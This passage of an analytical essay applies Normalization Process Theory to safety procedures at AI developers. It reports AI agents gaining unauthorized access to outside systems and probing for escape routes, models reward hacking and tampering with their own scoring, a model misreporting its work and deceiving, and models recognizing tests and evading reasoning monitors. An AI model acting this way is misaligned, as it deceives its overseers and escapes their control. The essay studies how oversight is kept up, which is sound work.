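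Researchers could also test NPT by using it to forecast which sites will keep a new practice going. They could interview staff at several dozen sites in the first few months and have people who do not know the outcomes rate each site on the four mechanisms. A year or two later, they could check records of what staff were doing. If highly rated sites were no more likely than the others to have kept the practice going, that would count against NPT. Poor interviews or ratings might explain one such failure, but they would be a less plausible explanation for repeated failures with different methods.

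The theory's practical advice could be wrong even if its explanations are correct. Researchers could test the advice by identifying the weakest mechanism at each site, then randomly assigning the site's staff to work on either that mechanism or another. If both groups did equally well, diagnosing the weakest mechanism would be of little use.

The invented company could try a small version of the forecasting test on twelve fairly new safety procedures. Someone who knows NPT would interview the people who carry them out and list the six she expects to be in use a year later, without showing anyone else the list. If exactly six are still in use, a person picking six at random would have only a 4 per cent chance of classifying at least ten of the twelve correctly. The company should test only minor procedures, because it would be wrong to let an important one lapse for the sake of an experiment.

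A colleague could make a rival list without interviews by choosing the six procedures that staff carried out most fully in the past month. If his list is just as accurate, the company can forecast from the logs. The interviews might still help the company decide what to do about the procedures that are likely to lapse.

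## Safety procedures in the training of AI models

The invented company can use its own logs and interviews to judge whether its safety procedures have become routine. Outsiders seldom have either for a real developer, so they depend mostly on what it publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a good deal in 2026, after AI agents in their tests gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems.

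### Five signs that a procedure has become routine

An outsider can look for five signs of embedding in these accounts. The signs are inferences from NPT's mechanisms, not part of the theory, and nobody has tested them.

- The procedure runs by default on every training run (collective action). If somebody has to remember to ask for it, one busy week can end it.
- People other than its inventors own it (cognitive participation). They fix what it finds and answer for it when it fails.
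- It has reserved staff time and computing power (collective action, and contextual integration in particular).
- A failed check stops or changes the run (coherence). People can act on a failure only if they have agreed what the check is for. This link is the loosest of the five, because stopping a run also takes trust and authority, which belong to collective action.
- Its results have changed the procedure (reflexive monitoring).

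The signs can indicate that a procedure is in routine use, but not that it makes models safer. The evidence for them is also one-sided, because the companies wrote most of it themselves while politicians and the press were asking what had gone wrong. Neither company describes its work in NPT's terms, so matching their accounts to the theory's mechanisms is a further inference.

### Monitoring what models write as they work

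Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language as they work. A developer can have other AI models read this text for signs that a model is about to cheat or exceed its instructions.

OpenAI had long monitored some of its models in this way, but acknowledged in August that it had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new rule that requires monitoring during all reinforcement-learning training and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rule specifies the work it covers, nobody has to decide run by run whether to monitor. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was also monitoring its most advanced models wherever its own staff used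 them with tools.

The monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they watch. A company that uses them on every run has committed real resources to the procedure, though anyone who later has to cut costs will be tempted to scale them back. The procedure also needs people to respond to alerts.

When the system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams must therefore justify continuing, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe to proceed. The procedure also involves the research team, although responding to alerts falls short of owning the procedure. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposed going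 further in September by having training stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

OpenAI had already changed its procedures once because of what it found through monitoring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that no earlier test had captured, and OpenAI paused access. Researchers turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. When they replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access. The sample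 was small, and OpenAI assessed the safeguards itself.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators of AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Monitoring can therefore be on for every run and still miss some of what a model does.

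The monitors may also have less to read. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, appears to do less of its thinking in readable text. OpenAI says it has worked to preserve this kind of monitoring, and it tests during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour. Without such tests, a company could keep running the same check and filing the same clean reports while the check detected less and less.

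### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if training has not taught the model to disguise it. If the program that scores an attempt can also read the reasoning, a model that writes "I'll just change the tests" may score worse than one that changes them without comment. Training will then favour models that don't mention the change.

OpenAI therefore tries to keep its models' reasoning out of supervision, so automated graders should not see it. In remarks collected in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, the company called this "controlled privacy" for its models. It also gave this as one reason ChatGPT users see only summaries of the reasoning, since the full text would be very difficult to keep out of supervision if it were part of the product.

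Compliance with this rule is hard to judge from outside because following it means not doing something. It requires no meetings or readers, and a run that breaks it can look like any other. Such a rule can also lapse without anybody deciding to drop it, as happened at Anthropic, which has a similar rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of its runs had trained on the model's reasoning by accident, although the company works hard to avoid this. Staff traced the fault to several misconfigurations in systems where messy code had built up over time.

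The weakness that account describes was probably in what NPT calls contextual integration, because the company's systems did not reliably support what its staff wanted to do. Nothing in the account suggests that people misunderstood the rule or objected to it. Anthropic responded with technical measures that make the accident less likely. An outsider assessing either company would want to know whether someone regularly checks for breaches, and what happens to a run that fails the check.

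### Reviewing the training environments

Anthropic has published more about how it reviews training environments. An environment is the setting for a training task, including the instructions, the tools and the program that scores the result. If the task is impossible or the scoring program is easy to exploit, the model may learn to cheat.

The company noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking only late in training, and then began building tools to monitor for it. It started with a handful of automated detectors, which grew into an automated review of every environment before and during each run.

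In February 2026 Anthropic acted on signs of reward hacking in a training run for a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments. This is good evidence that a failed check can change a run, because a company would not throw away that much work on a large model just for appearances.

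By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them, and a person had to rule on each one that the system flagged. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and wrote a specification that all environments must meet. Environment owners had to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another run. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

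Unlike many of the hospital programmes, the freeze gave people time for the new work and made environment owners responsible for faults that the monitoring team would otherwise have had to pursue. This ownership matters to Anthropic's wider plans because many goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* depend on people in many departments working together.

Human review of the flags was the weak point. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with environment owners to make the flags more precise.

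To find out what the review might prevent, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, this model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that the review is worth the effort, but training on so many faulty environments is an extreme case, and missing a few among many may do much less harm.

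In early April, Anthropic also began a company-wide effort to improve its defences, temporarily reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, so the effort was not a response to the incidents that became public in July.

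The effort did not prevent the incidents either. Anthropic concedes that it missed evaluations, especially those that other organizations built or ran. For most of these, the company had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found an incident from January that it had missed until August.

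Under NPT's third proposition, a temporary reassignment is risky because the effort may end when the engineers return to other work. Some of their changes can remain in place after that, such as the default block they set on outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters. But somebody still has to judge flagged environments carefully every week.

Even when a safeguard is on by default, someone needs to check where it applies. Anthropic has automated filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. The same gap could occur in a training procedure, though these filters are not one. The company needed a list of every place where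 the filters should have been running, and someone to check that they were running there.

### Safety cases before large runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and examines what it would mean for AI systems that a developer wants to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training.

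In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

Under the proposal, several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The volunteers who worked on responsible AI in 2019 had trouble getting any credit for it in their reviews, so the proposal would substantially change who is responsible for the work. However, some of the reviewers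 will also want the run to go ahead, which will make the veto harder to use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposals would be enough but thought them "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These are standing requirements, but they are too new for us to know whether OpenAI would stop a training run because its safety case was weak.

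Safety cases are also open to pseudo-normalization. Developers' staff already write long technical documents, so writing one more before each training run could become routine as easily as handing out guidebooks did in the WISE trial. A better sign of real normalization would be that reviewers had delayed or changed a run because the argument in its safety case was not good enough. If every safety case passes, either all the runs were safe or the reviewers have become used to approving them.

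### What lasted after the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents. The table lists the main pauses and the requirements or tools that accompanied each restart.

| What stopped | How long | What the company introduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation of research systems |
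| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Higher safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A detector for attempts to leave the environment |
| Outside cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | A common set of practices for the organizations that run them |
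| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | No live internet access, and continuous attempts to break out of its own systems |

The pauses were narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause announced in August covered only some aspects of training and that smaller runs continued. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest one, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

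Within a month of that restart, a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. It also tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut down a run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI itself set these conditions for restarting, and it announced the restart three weeks after the event.

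The pauses and Anthropic's reassignment of engineers were temporary responses, but several of the changes made during the pauses are standing rules. OpenAI's monitoring requirement applies to any sufficiently capable model, including future ones. Its ban on live internet access is also a general rule, which the company justified in November by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Stating the reason is helpful because anyone who wants to lift the ban later will have to argue that those conditions have changed. The attempts to break out began as a condition of one restart and have since become continuous.

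In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in response. A written rule is easier to pass on to new staff, but, as with Uganda's death reviews, it does not guarantee that anyone will follow it.

At the start of December 2026, the rules that followed the summer's incidents were all at most about four months old. They have not yet been tested by a long quiet period, the departure of the people who wrote them or a serious threat from a competitor. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI says that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and wants developers to adopt common checks. Common checks would remove one reason for dropping a procedure, but the proposal does not specify what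 a developer would have to show to pass.

### When AI agents do the work

NPT is a theory about work done by people, and AI models are taking over part of that work at AI developers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

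Agents can take over much of collective action, including some checks that would be impossible without them. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work.

However, an earlier, smaller search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts containing another incident. Anthropic discovered the omission only when assembling material for METR. Someone who read only the first search's results would have had no reason to doubt them.

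Cognitive participation still seems to matter when AI agents carry out a safety check, because people have to decide what the check should look for, answer its alerts, stop a run and notice when the check no longer works. Agents do not need to be persuaded that the check is part of their job, and they do not leave for another company. On this view, NPT applies to a smaller group of people, and losing one of them does more damage.

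The alternative of treating the agents as participants in the practice, because they interpret instructions and sometimes act outside them, stretches the theory too far. NPT explains what people do by their relationships, their workload and their idea of their job, and the studies behind it give no reason to think these explain a language model's behaviour.

Automation may also leave fewer people able to question a check. Suppose the invented company replaces its transcript readers with a monitor that examines all one million transcripts from a run, and one in a thousand contains reward hacking. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 8 per cent of its flags will be correct.

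Checking every flag at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours, compared with 17 for the old sample. The company will probably add a second model to sort the flags, much as OpenAI passes suspicious activity through several stages of automated investigation. With each added stage, people see less of what the models do. If most of the flags that reach human reviewers are still false, the reviewers may learn to dismiss them, which could be what happened at Anthropic.

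OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It has also warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Both may well be true, in which case the company will rely more on automated checks as its staff become less able to assess them.

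In an Anthropic experiment, Claude devised ways to reduce alignment failures. Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, and the company acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have damaged other abilities. The value of Claude's research therefore depended on what people had thought to measure.

The invented company could have people keep reading 200 random transcripts from each run, without first seeing the monitor's results. In the example, the monitor misses 100 cases in a million transcripts, so even perfect readers would find one of these only about once in fifty runs. The reading is still worth keeping because the readers would stay familiar with ordinary transcripts and might recognize a new kind of cheating that the monitor was not set up to find. A manager who judges the reading by how many cases it finds will overlook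 this benefit and want to cancel it.

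## Safety procedures in the decision to release a model

A release gives safety procedures a fixed place in the schedule. Training runs overlap, but each model goes on sale only once, after someone decides it is ready. The developer tests the model first, outsiders sometimes test it next, and a system card normally accompanies the release. OpenAI faced this decision three times in eleven weeks. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then held back a version, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

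The five signs of embedding apply to release as well as training, but here a failed check should delay, restrict or cancel a release rather than stop a training run. Outsiders can often see whether a developer repeats a check, and sometimes whether the result affected the release decision, but seldom who is responsible for the check or how much staff time it gets.

### Capability evaluations and thresholds

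Capability evaluations help a developer judge whether a model has reached a level that its safety framework treats as dangerous. OpenAI makes this assessment by default. It appears in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and in the card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biological and chemical risks. The model was also the first OpenAI had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, so the thresholds seem to have affected the conditions of the release, though they did not prevent it.

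Anthropic also makes these judgements repeatedly, but one of its thresholds is awkward to apply to a single model. It concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. That estimate did not show that the threshold had been reached, but did not rule it out.

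METR, the outside evaluator, had meanwhile been examining Anthropic's private data and interviewing its staff. It published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The table shows how the published judgements changed.

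| Date in 2026 | Where the judgement appeared | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | The speed-up was 1.5 times or more |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress was about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The risk was low, but the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
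| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company. This is a problem of coherence. A company's research can speed up between releases, partly through models it has not released, so evaluators could pass every model while the company as a whole crossed the threshold. The check on the company therefore needs to be scheduled separately from releases.

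Anthropic's August report also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, which makes earlier judgements harder to compare with later ones.

### Alignment tests

Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do, not what it can do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model obeyed restrictions, deceived users or misbehaved in realistic work. One test, which OpenAI added after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

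An incident in July changed the tests for a model released in early September, which is good evidence of reflexive monitoring. The test result is harder to interpret without the number of attempts. A model that never fails in 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 6 per cent, whereas after 1,000 attempts without a failure the limit is about 0.3 per cent. A good score for one model is also weak evidence of how the next will perform. Within four weeks, OpenAI had decided that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorized scope reliably enough to release.

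A test can also become less informative without anybody changing it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't establish this, but the worry is reasonable, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could keep the same score while behaving worse outside tests.

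### Tests by outsiders

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. This was unusual cooperation between competitors, but the models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. Unless they make it a standing arrangement, someone at each company has to persuade colleagues to take part each time.

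Outside organizations have since done more of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That was also a pilot, and it dealt with agents the companies used internally, not with whether a model should be released. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

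METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have become more regular. METR published one in October 2025 and others in March, May and November 2026. In May, METR (2026) updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match, so these reviews may affect what the company publishes. But they come too late to affect many releases. The November review covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 5.5.

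In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions.

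The arrangements differ a good deal, as the table shows. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
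|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
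| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. It also withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

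Several researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

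Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear could leave evaluators with less information, as fear may have done in Uganda's death reviews.

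Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR could hire more people and keep more distance, but it cannot give itself authority. Money is less of a problem, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

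METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is an early indication of what such access can achieve. METR published its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's public report understated how fast research was accelerating, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The risk of helping others go faster is a serious reason, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's word, and Anthropic decides how much METR can show.

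Under NPT's third proposition, the fixed terms are a weakness. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, after which somebody will have to find the money, staff and willingness to start again. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects more phases to follow. The arrangement will look more like a routine if the second phase begins after people have stopped writing about the first.

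### When a check stops a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

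This case is the clearest evidence that an alignment test can change a release. OpenAI gave up a product that had a planned release date, and did so the same day Anthropic launched a new model. Its loss was limited, though. OpenAI still had a strong model to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and it kept GPT-6.1's base model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. With less scrutiny, OpenAI might have made a different decision on the same test result.

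OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to the system card, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, although OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly over honest reporting. GPT-6.2 may still be much better at this than GPT-6.1. To find out whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard, an outsider would need all three models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI requires.

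### A rule loosened under competition

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. No model had yet put this commitment to the test when Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

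The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the risk from the others. But it is mainly about competitors, not about new evidence that the old safeguards were unnecessary, so it would count as drift under the test Barkett and colleagues propose for telling learning from drift. It also makes the rule hard to apply, because the companies are often close together, and each can then nearly always say that it has no significant lead.

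The new version relies more on regular risk reports and on a public list of goals. One goal, set in February, was to automate the search for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The automated method had to match everything that hundreds of participants in Anthropic's reward programme could find in its chemical and biological weapons filters. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and took it off the list on 19 October. A list of goals suits implementation, which can be finished, better than it suits embedding, because once a goal has left the list, outsiders have no regular report on whether anyone still uses the method.

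Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule required it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This counts against the view that the company will always put speed first. However, its leaders chose the delay, and different leaders, or the same ones with new shareholders, could choose otherwise next time.

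### System cards

The system card is the most firmly established of these procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic published one with each of the models discussed here, and readers who are used to them notice when one is missing. Some of the results are unflattering. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened during development and that it had adjusted what the models refuse in response.

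Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, Google's name for a system card, only in April. Google described the first version as experimental, but people outside the company were already using it. If a release procedure requires a card only at a "full" release, a developer can postpone the card by calling the release something else. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched that model in November 2025, so the lapse did not become the company's normal practice.

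Readers can also mistake a card for the work it describes. Staff write it near the end, when the release date is usually set, and a long card can describe tests whose results nobody would have acted on. The guidebooks in the WISE trial gave a similar false impression of success. A card would be better evidence of a working procedure if it listed what the developer had changed, delayed or refused to release because of the tests.

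### What governments can add

The European Union has the most direct powers over a release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

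Signatories of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support this commitment. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-like access. A shared minimum can bring in companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it also gives the others a less demanding standard to meet.

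Earlier voluntary commitments had uneven results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they had made under President Biden. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores show. The scores are also too old to indicate how companies will treat the accord.

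Supporters of mandates can point out that a law stays in force after its champion leaves. It also binds competitors, which would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The MOVE trial offers some support from health care, since the nurses' safety planning lasted under a government requirement. In a more recent example, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold. A misleading statement in a filing for investors can make the company liable, which may have encouraged it to be plain.

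Sceptics expect mandates to produce documents without changing decisions. Uganda's compulsory death reviews changed little in some places, and NASA's compulsory launch reviews did not stop the Challenger launch. Mandates for AI developers have an extra difficulty, because a regulator can require a test but may not be able to tell whether the model detected that it was being tested.

The laws are too new for either side to have much evidence from AI developers, and the two views are compatible. A duty to publish makes it more likely that a card, a framework or an incident report will exist and be published on time, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in what happens after a bad result. The European power to withdraw a model does give outsiders a say, as would Amodei's proposal of 30 November, which would let American regulators block a model's release or even its training.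 Such powers depend on officials who understand the tests and are willing to act against a popular product. If officials never act, developers may come to treat the review as a formality.

Suppose the invented company's release manager writes in a system card that a person reads 200 random transcripts from every run. If the law requires the company to follow its published procedures, the company can stop the reading only by breaking the law or by changing the text where others can see. This helps protect a practice that might otherwise lapse in a busy month. But the company's lawyers may advise the manager to write next time that staff review transcripts "as appropriate", which would be true even if they read none. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to report how many transcripts people read, how many planted cases they found, and which checkpoints they held back, instead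 of just describing the procedure.
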